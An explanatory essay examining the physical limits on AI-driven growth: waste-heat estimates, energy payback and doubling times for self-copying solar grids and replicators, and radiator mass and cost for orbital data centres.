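Two groups argued in 2026 that AI has brought heat limits much closer. Nachtrieb and Smith calculated that if energy demand grew by 15 percent a year, waste heat could boil Earth's surface, their Kelvin limit, in 67 years. They took the growth rate from data centres, whose power demand has grown at about that pace over the past five years, but applied it to the whole world's energy use. Data centres used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 50 gigawatts on average, which is about a quarter of one percent of all energy use. Total energy use is growing by only about 2 percent a year.

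If data centres alone grew by 15 percent a year, their heat would take about 63 years to reach 600 terawatts and a little over 100 years to reach the Kelvin limit. Both estimates assume that the growth of the past five years continues for many decades. Nachtrieb and Smith say it could slow because of electricity costs, more efficient hardware, a shift from training models to running them, and a shortage of new human-written text to train on.

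The 67 years is also an upper bound. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, points out that Earth would become uninhabitable well before its surface boiled. If all energy use grew by 15 percent a year, it would reach the level that causes 1 °C of warming in about 23 years and the runaway greenhouse threshold in about 49. The exact boiling threshold has much less effect on the timing. The 67-year figure corresponds to about 22,000 times today's energy use, assuming a starting temperature of about 255 K, the temperature at which Earth radiates to space. Starting from the actual surface temperature halves that limit but shortens the wait only to 62 years.

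The second claim has a much shorter deadline. In 2009 a group of scientists proposed nine planetary boundaries, limits on environmental damage within which humanity could live safely. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, propose the heat from AI as a tenth. They warn that the world will cross a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years. Their calculation has three inputs:

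- The world is 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming, which they treat as the point where ecosystems begin to collapse irreversibly.
- Warming the planet by 1 °C takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so 0.3 °C takes 1.42 × 10²³.
- Earth now gains 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, because it absorbs more energy than it radiates.

Dividing the second figure by the third gives 6.5 years. None of the inputs includes heat from AI. The energy Earth is gaining comes almost entirely from greenhouse gases, and Zhu and Zhu themselves call carbon emissions the main driver and AI's heat "currently a minor factor". The 6.5 years is therefore an estimate of when greenhouse warming will reach 1.5 °C. It is probably too short, because it implies warming of 0.46 °C a decade, well above the 0.2 to 0.3 °C measured recently. The threshold is also doubtful. Governments adopted 1.5 °C as a goal in the Paris Agreement because risks rise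 with warming, not because scientists had found that ecosystems collapse at that temperature.

Zhu and Zhu add that unrestrained AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. For waste heat alone to do that, AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 terawatts over the period, or 10 to 20 times the world's energy use. Data centres, which use 50 gigawatts today, would have to double their power use every three or four months. At 15 percent a year, their power use doubles about every five years. An industrial explosion might produce growth that fast, but the recent growth in data centres is not evidence that one has begun.

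*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) also argues that AI could cool the planet by making the economy less wasteful. One example, in the first part of the work, is software that finds better routes for cargo ships and saves far more fuel than it uses. The equation for Earth's energy gain adds human waste heat and AI's heat, then subtracts the waste heat that AI prevents. But Earth gains about 35 times as much energy each year as people use, so even an economy that gave off no heat would reduce the gain by only about 3 percent. Better shipping routes would help the climate mainly by cutting carbon dioxide emissions, which the equation leaves out.

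## How fast factories and power plants can copy themselves

Power use can double every month only if power plants, and the factories that make them, can build copies of themselves in a month or less. Every copy takes energy, which has to come from the plants that already exist. This limits the growth rate even of an economy far below its heat ceiling.

### Payback time as a speed limit

The energy payback time of a power plant is how long it must run to deliver as much energy as it took to build. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. If its owner spends all its output on making more panels, it pays for a tenth of a new panel each day, so the stock of panels grows by at most a tenth a day. In general:

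growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ payback time

doubling time ≥ 0.69 × payback time

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. It appears because new panels start supplying energy to make more panels before the old ones have generated enough for a full copy of themselves. Panels that generate the energy needed to make them in ten days can therefore double in number in about seven days, or more slowly if some of their energy goes to anything other than growth.

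The payback times of a system's parts add up. If it takes two days of a grid's output to make its panels, two days to make its batteries and six days to make its wires, the grid's payback time is ten days.

An ordinary silicon solar farm takes about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Binder estimated that an automated economy using existing production methods could double every year, and he found that energy was the slowest part to copy. In an economy powered by ordinary solar farms, electricity generation had a payback time of 1.6 years, compared with about three weeks for iron and steel. But making all energy free in the version of his model that uses today's mix of fuels raised the maximum growth rate by only about 30 percent, because machine tools and steel then became the limit.

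### A solar grid designed to copy itself

Binder worked out how quickly a solar grid could generate the energy needed to build it if engineers designed it for fast copying instead of long life. His panel is a sheet of plastic film rather than a glass module, and robots would unroll it over the ground and pin it down with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs sunlight very strongly, each half a micrometre thick. The sheet weighs 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year, whereas today's panels last about 25. One year is enough when the stock doubles every few weeks, because nearly all the panels are young.

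A square metre of this film would take 4.1 megajoules to make and would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night in a sunny place. At that rate, it would take about 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

Including the rest of the grid raises the payback time to 10.4 days. Copper cables collect the current, converters raise its voltage, and an aluminium line on steel towers carries it 1,000 kilometres. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust, supply power at night. The panels account for 1.8 days of the total, which is more than the 28 hours above because extra panels have to cover losses in the batteries and the line. The batteries account for 2.0 days and the electrical equipment for 6.6, nearly all of it for the long line. The total would fall to 4.3 days if the factories were next to the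 panels and rise to 28 days with a 3,000-kilometre line.

Better technology could shorten these times, but only down to a thermodynamic limit. If every process in the design used the minimum possible energy, the payback time of the 1,000-kilometre grid would be 3.4 days.

### Adding delays and factories

Payback time doesn't account for when the energy is spent. Energy spent earlier counts for more, because it could have been used to build panels in the meantime. If the economy doubles every 16 days, energy used to smelt aluminium 16 days before the new grid switches on counts double. The physical steps are mostly short. Aluminium spends about a day in the smelter, copper takes a week to refine, and a solar field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. On average, the energy is spent a little over two days before the grid starts working.

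The factories matter more. A smelter that runs for decades spreads the energy of its own construction over a vast amount of metal, so that energy hardly counts. In an economy that doubles every 13 days, the average machine is only 19 days old and has had little time to earn back what it cost. Binder allows for this by estimating a break-even time for each of 36 industrial processes, meaning how long a plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. The payback time then depends on the growth rate itself:

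payback time = 10.4 days + 154 × growth rate

The growth rate here is a fraction per day, and 154 is the sum of each process's share of the payback time multiplied by its break-even time. Aluminium smelting is the largest item, contributing about 3 days to the payback time, with a break-even time of 16 days. The growth rate can be at most one over the payback time, so the two conditions together give a payback time of 18.7 days and a doubling time of 13 days.

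The last column of the table adds supply-chain delays and construction time. Most plants would take two or three weeks to build. Those that run hottest could take five, because their linings crack if heated too quickly.

| Design | Energy payback | Doubling time, counting factories | Doubling time, counting factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories beside panels, no batteries | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
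| Factories beside panels, with batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, with batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |
| 1,000 km line, no batteries | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |

The designs without batteries lose much of their advantage when the calculation includes factories, because the factories sit idle every night. A long power line without batteries also needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium, because it has to carry the noon peak instead of a steady flow.

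Binder's results are not very sensitive to his assumptions about transport or factory design. Adding a delay of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain still gives doubling times between about ten days and a month. Replacing his lightweight factories with ones as energy-intensive as today's raises the doubling time from 13 days to 32.

The individual technologies are less certain. No one yet makes these perovskite panels at scale, and one of the battery catalysts has run for only hundreds of hours, while the design needs it to run for a year. Binder also relied on an AI model, Claude, to estimate how big the factories would be and how long they would take to build. Raw materials could also interrupt the growth. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, a little over two doublings from today's power use, unless engineers found substitutes or new sources.

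These limits apply only to the energy system. This kind of grid could double every 9 to 23 days at best, depending on its design, but the whole economy could take much longer. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could plausibly grow more slowly, though he finds them much harder to analyse from basic physics.

### How much of the payback time goes on cooling

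Making the heat exchangers for Binder's converters takes about 0.15 of the 10.4 days of grid output. Making the coolers for the batteries, which lose almost half the energy put into them, takes about 0.19 days. If neither the converters nor the batteries needed cooling, the 13-day doubling time would fall by only about seven hours.

The battery cooler also shows how little energy it takes to make equipment that sheds heat into air. For every megajoule a battery delivers each day, it releases roughly 0.8 megajoules of heat, and the cooler that removes this heat weighs 31 grams, so a kilogram of cooler sheds about 300 watts. Making that kilogram takes about 12 megajoules, which is as much energy as it sheds in about 11 hours. Even if every joule the economy used had to pass through such a cooler, this would add only 11 hours to the energy payback time. A machine in space has to use radiators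 instead, which can be much heavier.

### How hot a growing industry runs

Any industry that copies itself releases heat as it grows, whatever its machines are for. In one doubling time, each kilogram of machinery has to produce another kilogram, and nearly all the energy that takes becomes heat. So:

heat per kilogram = embodied energy ÷ doubling time

Embodied energy is the energy needed to make a kilogram of a material. It is about 13 megajoules for steel, 28 for common plastics, 37 for copper and 76 for aluminium. The table uses 30 megajoules. Binder's grid averages nearer 20, because much of its weight is iron ore that needs little processing. The heat figures are for each kilogram present at the start of a doubling. Averaged over the growing mass, they are about 30 percent lower, and lower still if some of the energy stays in the new metal as chemical energy.

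| Doubling time | Heat per kilogram of machinery | Air needed per kilogram, if it warms by 10 °C | Share of all power spent on making coolers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1 watt | 0.08 litres a second | 0.1 percent |
| A month | 12 watts | 1 litre a second | 1 percent |
| A day | 350 watts | 29 litres a second | 30 percent |

The last column assumes that all the heat leaves through coolers like the one on Binder's batteries. The share is the growth rate multiplied by the cooler's 11-hour payback time.

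Per kilogram, living tissue releases about as much heat as an industry that doubles every year. Most forms of life use energy at about 1 watt per kilogram, according to *Life's Energy and Information* (Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li, 2020). An industry that doubled every month would release about twelve times as much heat per kilogram, which ordinary fans could easily remove. Daily doubling would release roughly 350 watts per kilogram, which familiar equipment could still handle. A hairdryer weighs about half a kilogram and puts 2,000 watts into a stream of air, or 4,000 watts per kilogram. Water could remove the heat with less flow than air, since half a litre a minute, warming by 10 °C, carries away 350 watts.

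Heat limits how tightly a fast-growing industry can pack its machines. With a steady wind, an industrial zone 30 kilometres wide could release roughly 1,000 watts per square metre if its operators accepted air about 5 °C warmer on the downwind side. That allows about a tonne of machinery per square metre at yearly doubling, about 80 kilograms at monthly doubling (similar to the weight of cars in a full car park), and only 3 kilograms at daily doubling. Faster growth would therefore require more space between machines, and distance adds to the energy needed for construction. In Binder's results, the 1,000-kilometre line takes more energy to build than the panels and batteries combined.

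### Why small things copy faster

A sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius, but its surface area grows only with the square. A sphere half as wide has twice as much surface per kilogram, so it can take in food or sunlight, and give off heat, twice as fast for its weight. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) use this argument in *The Industrial Explosion* to suggest that an economy of self-copying machines would shift towards smaller and smaller ones.

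Small machines can shed heat much more easily than large ones. Freitas estimated that a simple molecular assembler might copy itself in about 100 seconds. If building it released 100 megajoules per kilogram, it would give off a million watts per kilogram. By the standard formula for heat conduction, a sphere with a radius of one micrometre could release heat at this rate in still air while staying only about 0.03 °C warmer than the air. The temperature difference grows with the square of the radius, so a sphere with a radius of one centimetre would have to be millions of degrees hotter than the air. Microscopic machines could therefore copy themselves at speeds that would vaporise a machine the size of a golf ball, although the heat would still have to leave the planet.

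The fastest-growing organisms that live on light are also tiny. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* reports that this single-celled cyanobacterium doubled in 1.9 hours at 41 °C, under constant light, with about seventy times as much carbon dioxide as ordinary air contains. More recently, *Genomic analysis and biochemical profiling of an unaxenic strain of Synechococcus sp* gives a doubling time of 1.5 hours for the same strain and between 2 and 12 hours for several others.

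Duckweed, a floating plant a few millimetres across or smaller, doubles more slowly. *The World Smallest Plants (Wolffia Sp.) as Potential Species* reports a best laboratory doubling time of 29.3 hours. The review *Duckweed (Wolffia globosa, Wolffia arrhiza, and Lemna minor) as novel therapeutic food* gives four to five days on open water, which is probably a better guide to an outdoor crop. Binder's plastic film recovers the energy used to make it in 28 hours, so the film by itself could double in about 20 hours, faster than the best duckweed.

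Davidson and Hadshar look at animals instead, because bacteria may be too simple to build complicated machines. Under ideal conditions, a pair of fruit flies could become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling in a little over one day, and rats can double in about six weeks. They conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. This comparison is somewhat optimistic, because flies and rats eat food that plants have already made from sunlight. Their doubling times therefore leave out the energy payback that dominates Binder's calculation. A robot economy would have to collect its own energy and start from ore.

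Machines that collected their own sunlight could still be quick if they were small enough. Freitas derived a replication time for solar-powered specks floating in the air:

replication time = 4 × density × energy per kilogram × radius ÷ (3 × light-collecting share of surface × efficiency × sunlight)

This time is the energy needed to build the speck divided by the power it collects. If building it takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, and half its surface collects light at 10 percent efficiency, a speck with a radius of one micrometre needs about 4 to 15 hours to collect that energy. A speck with a tenth of that radius would need a tenth as long, but Freitas calculated that ultraviolet light would destroy specks that small before they had made enough copies, because they would have no room for a shield.

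The growth would also stop being exponential once the specks began to shade one another, which he called the "opacity brake effect". For one-micrometre specks, this would happen when about 1.4 billion tonnes of them had spread around the planet. After that, their total mass would grow by the same amount every hour, however many there were.

Binder argues that nanotechnology would still take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, because it would need the same batteries and power lines as any other system. But if tiny machines could do everything where the sunlight fell, he can't rule out that energy production could double in several days.

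### Freitas's speed limit for runaway replicators

Freitas's estimate that machines would take about 20 months to consume the living world, the "gray goo" scenario, assumes that only waste heat limits their growth. Unlike solar-powered specks, these machines would get both energy and carbon from the living matter they consume, so sunlight would not limit them.

He began with a maximum temperature for Earth's surface and used the Stefan-Boltzmann law to find how much extra heat the planet could radiate at that temperature. He then divided the heat released in the last doubling by that power to get the shortest time the doubling can take. A surface 4 °C warmer than in his starting case radiates about 10,000 terawatts more. He calculated that the conversion releases about 5 × 10²³ joules, so the last doubling takes at least 5 × 10⁷ seconds, about 19 months.

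That is where he gets 20 months for the whole process, but his own reasoning implies a longer time. Once the machines reach the temperature limit, their total power can't rise. They then build the same mass each day, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. All the doublings together take twice as long as the last one, or a little over three years.

Other assumptions would shorten the estimate. Freitas defines his 100 megajoules as the heat released per kilogram of finished product, but his total matches 100 megajoules per kilogram of living matter. He estimates that only about 23 percent of that matter could become machines, because they need so much carbon. If the machines released 100 megajoules per kilogram of their own mass, and built half of that mass in the last doubling, that doubling would take only about two months. The actual time would be somewhat longer, because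 breaking down the rest of the living matter would also release heat.

His climate formula leaves out the greenhouse effect and the time the ocean takes to warm. These omissions partly cancel. With feedbacks, 10,000 terawatts would eventually warm Earth by 17 °C or more. But in the two-layer ocean model, three years at that power would warm it by about 6 °C, which is not far from his estimate of 4 °C.

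In a mailing-list message, *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, McCluskey (2000) disputed a more basic assumption: that all the heat would force the machines to run hotter and so slow their spread. Freitas's own numbers give this objection some support. He calculated that burning all living matter at once would release about 10²³ joules, which would warm the oceans by only about 0.01 °C if it were mixed evenly through them. But he anticipated the objection, arguing that the machines would be touching wood and leaves, not seawater, and that still air insulates well, so the heat would build up around them. This reply seems right for machines spread over forests, but it is weaker for machines that could pump their heat into the sea, though they would have to build the pumps.

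The limit depends most on how much heat the machines release for each kilogram they build. Freitas cites an estimate by K. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, that nearly reversible chemistry might cut this heat from 100 megajoules per kilogram to 0.1. In Freitas's table, the last doubling at 4 °C of warming would then take 14 hours instead of 19 months. No one has designed a machine that efficient, and Freitas thought early machines were unlikely to do much better than enzymes in living things, which release roughly 40 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon that plants fix.

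## How heavy radiators are, and how much that slows growth in space

An air cooler on Earth takes about 11 hours to shed as much heat as the energy used to make it. Machines in space need radiators instead. The radiators on the International Space Station would take about three months to do the same, and the ones engineers now propose for data centres in orbit would take about a week or less. Radiators that take a week would slow a fast-growing industry a little, but ones that take three months would be the main limit on its growth.

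### From the chip to empty space

Heat leaves a computer chip through a cold plate, a metal block that sits against the chip and has channels inside. A pump pushes liquid through the channels and along a pipe to a large, thin radiator panel. The liquid warms the panel, which emits infrared from both faces, and then flows back to the chip a little cooler.

Heat moves along this path only if each stage is cooler than the one before, so the panel always runs cooler than the chips. The coolant itself cools by several degrees as it crosses the panel, and its flow sets how many:

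flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity of the liquid × temperature change)

Carrying away a megawatt of heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 24 litres a second. If the water loses one atmosphere of pressure in the pipes and the pump is 50 percent efficient, the pump uses about 5 kilowatts, or half a percent of the heat carried away. Halving the temperature change would let the panel run slightly hotter, but it would double the flow, and pushing twice the flow through the same pipes takes up to eight times the pump power. Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, warns in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that pump power can therefore rise much faster than the flow.

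The specific power of a radiator is the heat it sheds per kilogram:

specific power = net watts per square metre ÷ kilograms per square metre

A panel that sheds a net 600 watts per square metre and weighs 3 kilograms per square metre has a specific power of 200 watts per kilogram. The weight should include the pipes, pumps, liquid and folding frame as well as the panel, and published figures disagree partly because they include different parts.

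### Heat from the Sun and Earth

A radiator near Earth also absorbs heat. Some comes straight from the Sun, some is sunlight that Earth reflects, and some is Earth's own infrared. A little more comes from the satellite's other parts. Turyshev's sizing equation subtracts all of it:

area = heat to shed ÷ (emissivity × view factor × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴ − absorbed heat)

The view factor accounts for the direction the panel faces and for anything that blocks its view of space, including its own folds. With an emissivity of 0.9, a view factor of 0.85 and a temperature of 350 K, the panel emits 651 watts per square metre. A panel that absorbs a fifth as much as it emits needs 25 percent more area than one that absorbs nothing, and a panel that absorbs two-fifths as much needs 67 percent more.

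Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calculates in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) how much heat a white-painted panel sheds at 20 °C. Each square metre of panel emits 770 watts from its two faces combined and absorbs 137 watts, 123 of them from direct sunlight, so it sheds a net 633 watts.

Two assumptions in this calculation are wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions. The paint absorbs 9 percent of sunlight but would absorb about 92 percent of Earth's infrared, because a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Forethought uses 9 percent for both. An upright panel, with its faces towards the horizon, would therefore take in about 107 watts of Earth's infrared per square metre, not 5. Forethought also assumes that full sunlight always falls on one face, but a satellite can avoid this by holding its panel edge-on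 to the Sun. With both corrections, the panel sheds about 650 watts per square metre, so Forethought's 633 is still a good estimate.

Radiators are easiest to keep edge-on to the Sun in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, because the Sun shines from the same side all year. Solar panels also get almost constant light there. Pointing matters more as ultraviolet light and dirt darken the radiators' paint. Once dark enough to absorb 30 percent of sunlight, a radiator facing the Sun would take in 410 watts per square metre, more than half of what it emits at 20 °C.

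### What has flown and what has not

The space station's main cooling system sheds about 70 kilowatts through 422 square metres of panel, according to Fanatical Futurist (2026), which credits the figures to the research firm SemiAnalysis. That is about 170 watts per square metre. Forethought gives a figure of about 13 watts per kilogram for the station's radiators, which implies that each square metre weighs roughly 13 kilograms.

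NASA designed these radiators in the 1990s to cool people and laboratory equipment rather than to save weight on a computer. Their ammonia coolant leaves the panels at about −40 °C, and panels that cold radiate little heat. Forethought's more cautious design sheds 3.8 times as much heat per square metre as the station's, mainly because it is warmer, and weighs 3.6 times less per square metre. Together, these differences raise the heat shed per kilogram of radiator from 13 to 175 watts.

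Several published estimates lie between those two. *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016) gives 25 kilograms per kilowatt, or 40 watts per kilogram, for the radiators of a spacecraft NASA was then planning to send to an asteroid. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has since built panels from a carbon composite that conducts heat very well. Forethought estimates from the test results that a complete system would reach about 90 watts per kilogram, but NASA has tested the panels only on the ground.

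In a second paper, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Turyshev sizes a radiator for 1.25 megawatts of heat, the output of a megawatt of computing plus pumps and other equipment. The panel runs at 350 K, sheds a net 500 watts per square metre and weighs 5 kilograms per square metre. The radiator therefore covers 2,500 square metres, weighs 12.5 tonnes and sheds 100 watts per kilogram.

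Forethought's less cautious design reaches 360 watts per kilogram at only 40 °C, even though Turyshev's panel is hotter and should emit more. One reason is that Turyshev's equation counts emission from only one face of the panel, while Forethought counts both. If his 5 kilograms per square metre describes a panel that emits from both faces, its specific power is about 200 watts per kilogram. Most of the remaining difference comes from weight. Forethought assumes a carbon-fibre panel one millimetre thick and adds 50% to its weight for plumbing, for a total of 2.4 kilograms per square metre. Turyshev gives a range of 2 to 10 kilograms per square metre, including the folding structure and protection against punctures.

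*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the lightest design, a 2-by-3-metre radiator with thin aluminium tubes and graphite fins. It weighs about 5 kilograms and sheds 2 kilowatts.

| Radiator | Net watts per square metre | Kilograms per square metre | Watts per kilogram | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | 170 | 13 | 13 | In orbit |
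| NASA carbon composite | – | – | 90 | Tested on the ground |
| Turyshev | 500 | 5 | 100 | Calculation |
| Forethought, cautious | 633 | 3.6 | 175 | Calculation |
| Forethought, lighter and warmer | 866 | 2.4 | 360 | Calculation |
| Bargatin and colleagues | 330 | 0.8 | 400 | Preliminary design |

Only the space station's radiators have worked in orbit at anything close to the size of a data centre. SpaceX may soon test a better one. In June 2026 it revealed AI1, a satellite that would run 120 kilowatts of computing on average and 150 at peak. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) reports that its radiator would have an area of 110 square metres and sit edge-on to the Sun, shedding about 1,400 watts per square metre from both faces combined. It would shed about twice as much heat as the space station's radiators from a quarter of the area. By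 the Stefan-Boltzmann law, this requires an average panel temperature of about 70 °C.

SpaceX has not published the radiator's weight, but the whole satellite would provide about 70 kilowatts per tonne, which implies a mass of a little over two tonnes at peak power. Because the radiator is only part of that mass, it must reject more than 70 watts of heat per kilogram. If it made up a third of the satellite's mass, it would reject a little over 200 watts per kilogram, close to Forethought's cautious estimate. SpaceX plans to launch two prototypes in early 2027.

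NVIDIA and SpaceX announced another orbital system on 1 December 2026, with 72 NVIDIA chips, a liquid loop and radiators that unfold in orbit. NVIDIA is aiming for a launch in 2027 and wants the computing package to weigh a third as much as the equivalent rack on the ground. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) points out that the weight target excludes the radiators and solar panels, and that NVIDIA has published no sustained performance figure for a satellite in orbit. A satellite with enough electricity might still have to slow its chips if it could not shed heat fast enough.

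### Whether cooling makes orbital data centres too expensive

Commentators disagree about how serious a problem cooling is. Tom's Hardware called it "the elephant in the room" for AI1. *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges* (Pan, 2026) argues that the physics of cooling may be the biggest obstacle the industry has yet to reckon with. *Cooling in space* (Angeris, 2026) starts from the same radiation law and concludes that the cooling is "definitely doable". Under that law, a large enough panel can shed any amount of heat, so the disagreement is about how much the panel weighs and what it costs to launch.

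Forethought estimates that radiators would make up 13 percent of an orbital data centre's mass and 4.5 percent of its cost in a conservative case, and 8 percent of its mass and about 2 percent of its cost in a median case. That would be less than data centres on the ground spend on cooling over a similar period. The cost share is low mainly because chips and other computing equipment are so expensive, at $25.6 billion per gigawatt.

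In the most pessimistic estimates Forethought found, radiators make up 60 percent of a satellite's mass. If the rest of the satellite weighed the same, it would be about 2.3 times as heavy as one with 10 percent radiators. Forethought calculates that without any improvement on the 1990s design, the extra cost would be over $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, or $3.5 billion at $100.

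These figures look too low. At 13 watts per kilogram, a gigawatt needs 77,000 tonnes of radiator, which would cost $19 billion to launch at the higher price and $7.7 billion at the lower. Forethought's extra cost implies roughly 33,000 tonnes, at about 30 watts per kilogram. Its broader conclusion still holds if radiators reach 100 watts per kilogram, because a gigawatt would then need 10,000 tonnes of radiator, which would cost $1 billion to launch at $100 per kilogram.

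Kilograms per kilowatt for the whole satellite is a better measure of a design than the radiator's share of the mass. In the tethered design that Bargatin and colleagues propose, radiators make up half the weight of each 10-kilogram computing unit, but only because the solar panels and electronics are also extremely light. Their units weigh about 5 kilograms per kilowatt, compared with 14 for AI1 and 34 to 59 for a megawatt of computing in Turyshev's first paper. Turyshev's figure includes many things that the lightest concepts leave out or treat briefly, such as propulsion, shielding and a margin for growth in the design.

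### One large station or many small ones

If all of a station's heat starts in one place, its radiator rejects less heat per kilogram as the station grows, because the pipes have to carry each watt further. The panel area needed per watt is the same at any size.

If the cooling water warms by 10 °C and flows at 2 metres a second, each metre between chips and panel adds about 24 grams of water per kilowatt, counting the water in both the outgoing and return pipes. At Forethought's cautious figure of 175 watts per kilogram, the panels and their short pipes weigh 5.7 kilograms per kilowatt, so the water alone would weigh as much once the average distance reached about 240 metres.

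A one-gigawatt station would need about 1.6 square kilometres of these panels. If they formed a square around a central block of chips, heat would travel an average of about 500 metres. The water carrying it would weigh 12 kilograms per kilowatt, and specific power would fall from 175 to less than 60 watts per kilogram, before counting the pipe walls. For a 100-kilowatt satellite, the average distance would be about 5 metres and the water would weigh about 0.1 kilograms per kilowatt. A coolant that boils at the chip and condenses in the panel carries far more heat per kilogram. Such a coolant would make large stations more practical, but Turyshev notes that it makes them more complicated and their faults harder to manage.

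The second problem with size is punctures. Tiny meteoroids and pieces of debris hit satellites at several kilometres a second, and a single hole can empty a coolant loop. In Turyshev's model the chance that a radiator escapes any puncture is:

chance of no puncture = e^(−hits per square metre per year × area × years)

If a 100-square-metre panel has a 95 percent chance of lasting five years without a leak, a single loop across 2,500 square metres has a 28 percent chance, and one across 25,000 square metres has almost none. Splitting the 2,500 square metres into 25 separate loops would not prevent leaks, but they would disable only 5 percent of the cooling on average. Each loop needs its own valves, sensors and pump, which add weight. AI1 already has some protection against leaks, including spare pumping loops and shielding against meteoroids, according to Quartz (2026).

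Large stations also face a limit on how much one rocket can carry. Starcloud, a start-up, proposes that rockets deliver computing modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central spine. If each module brought its own radiators, they would weigh about 230 tonnes at 175 watts per kilogram, more than the 150 to 200 tonnes that SpaceX's Starship might lift. At 360 watts per kilogram, they would weigh 110 tonnes.

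Small satellites avoid the long pipes, but each needs its own computer, thrusters, antennas and steering. Turyshev estimates that equipment other than solar panels, batteries and radiators weighs 7 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt for a one-megawatt satellite and 7 to 40 for a 100-kilowatt one. Very small satellites would need more per kilowatt. But losing one 100-kilowatt satellite from a one-gigawatt group of 10,000 removes only 0.01 percent of the group's computing power. Turyshev's standard case is a cluster of 100-kilowatt satellites, each with its own cooling system so that a leak in one cannot disable the others.

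Chips in separate satellites also exchange data more slowly than chips in one building. Forethought therefore expects orbital data centres to start by running finished AI models rather than training new ones. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a few chips can handle each request to a finished model.

A single structure can have short pipes if the chips are spread along it. Bargatin and colleagues propose thousands of small computing units on a set of three tethers hanging vertically in orbit. Gravity pulls the lower end down while the orbital motion pulls the upper end outward, which keeps the tethers taut. Each unit has its own solar panels, water loop and radiator, so neither heat nor electricity has to travel more than a few metres. A 2-megawatt chain would be a few kilometres long. The researchers argue that the chain would be easier to keep clear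 of other satellites than a swarm of separate craft.

### A panel that is collector, computer and radiator

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) takes the same idea further. It describes a satellite made of flat panels, each about 1.7 metres square and less than 7 millimetres thick. The front of each panel always faces the Sun and is covered in solar cells, and the back is the radiator. A single computing module between them receives about one kilowatt from the cells.

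The back of the panel is a vapour chamber, a flat, sealed box containing a little water at low pressure. Water boils where the module touches the chamber, and the vapour spreads and condenses on the cooler parts of the radiator. A fine mesh wick draws the liquid back to the module. The chamber has no moving parts, and the researchers estimate that the chips would be only 5 to 7 °C warmer than the radiator. Vapour chambers work well over up to about a metre, which is why the panels are small.

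The solar cells shed most of their waste heat from the front of the panel, but some leaks through to the back. At about 35 °C, the back sheds roughly 450 watts per square metre of heat from the cells and chips. The radiator weighs 2.4 kilograms per square metre, so it sheds about 190 watts per kilogram, only slightly more than Forethought's cautious design. The radiator makes up three-quarters of the panel's weight.

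The design saves weight because the radiator also holds up the solar cells, so the satellite needs no separate solar wings. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a 150-tonne satellite would provide 16 megawatts of computing, or about 110 kilowatts per tonne, compared with about 70 for AI1. The sheet would be about 20 metres wide and 2.2 kilometres long, and Starship could carry it rolled up. A larger satellite would need more panels but not longer pipes, so its weight per watt would not rise with size.

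No one has flown this design, and the estimate depends on custom versions of nearly every component. The vapour chamber has to survive launch, the change from air pressure to a vacuum, and years of small impacts. A puncture would disable only one of about 16,000 panels, so the design would tolerate damage far better than one with a few large loops.

### Radiator payback time

A radiator's payback time is how long it takes to shed as much heat as the energy used to make it:

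radiator payback time = embodied energy per kilogram ÷ specific power

Nearly every watt that a space industry uses requires radiator capacity, so the radiators' payback time adds to that of the solar panels, cables and other equipment. Solar panels don't need radiators for the sunlight they fail to convert, because they shed that heat from their own surfaces.

The table assumes a round embodied energy of 100 megajoules per kilogram, somewhat above the 76 megajoules for aluminium. Carbon fibre can take two or three times as much, which would lengthen every time in the table in proportion. The last two columns show how much of its power an industry would have to use for making radiators to double every year or every month.

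| Specific power (watts per kilogram) | Payback time | Shortest doubling time, from radiators alone | Power spent on radiators, doubling yearly | Power spent on radiators, doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 89 days | 62 days | 17 percent | Impossible |
| 40 | 29 days | 20 days | 5 percent | 66 percent |
| 90 | 13 days | 9 days | 2 percent | 29 percent |
| 175 | 6.6 days | 4.6 days | 1 percent | 15 percent |
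| 360 | 3.2 days | 2.2 days | 0.6 percent | 7 percent |

An industry that doubled every year could use radiators as heavy per watt as the space station's, and making them would take a sixth of its power. It could not double every month with those radiators, because making them would take twice as much power as it had. With radiators that shed 175 watts per kilogram, monthly doubling is possible, and making them takes about a seventh of all power.

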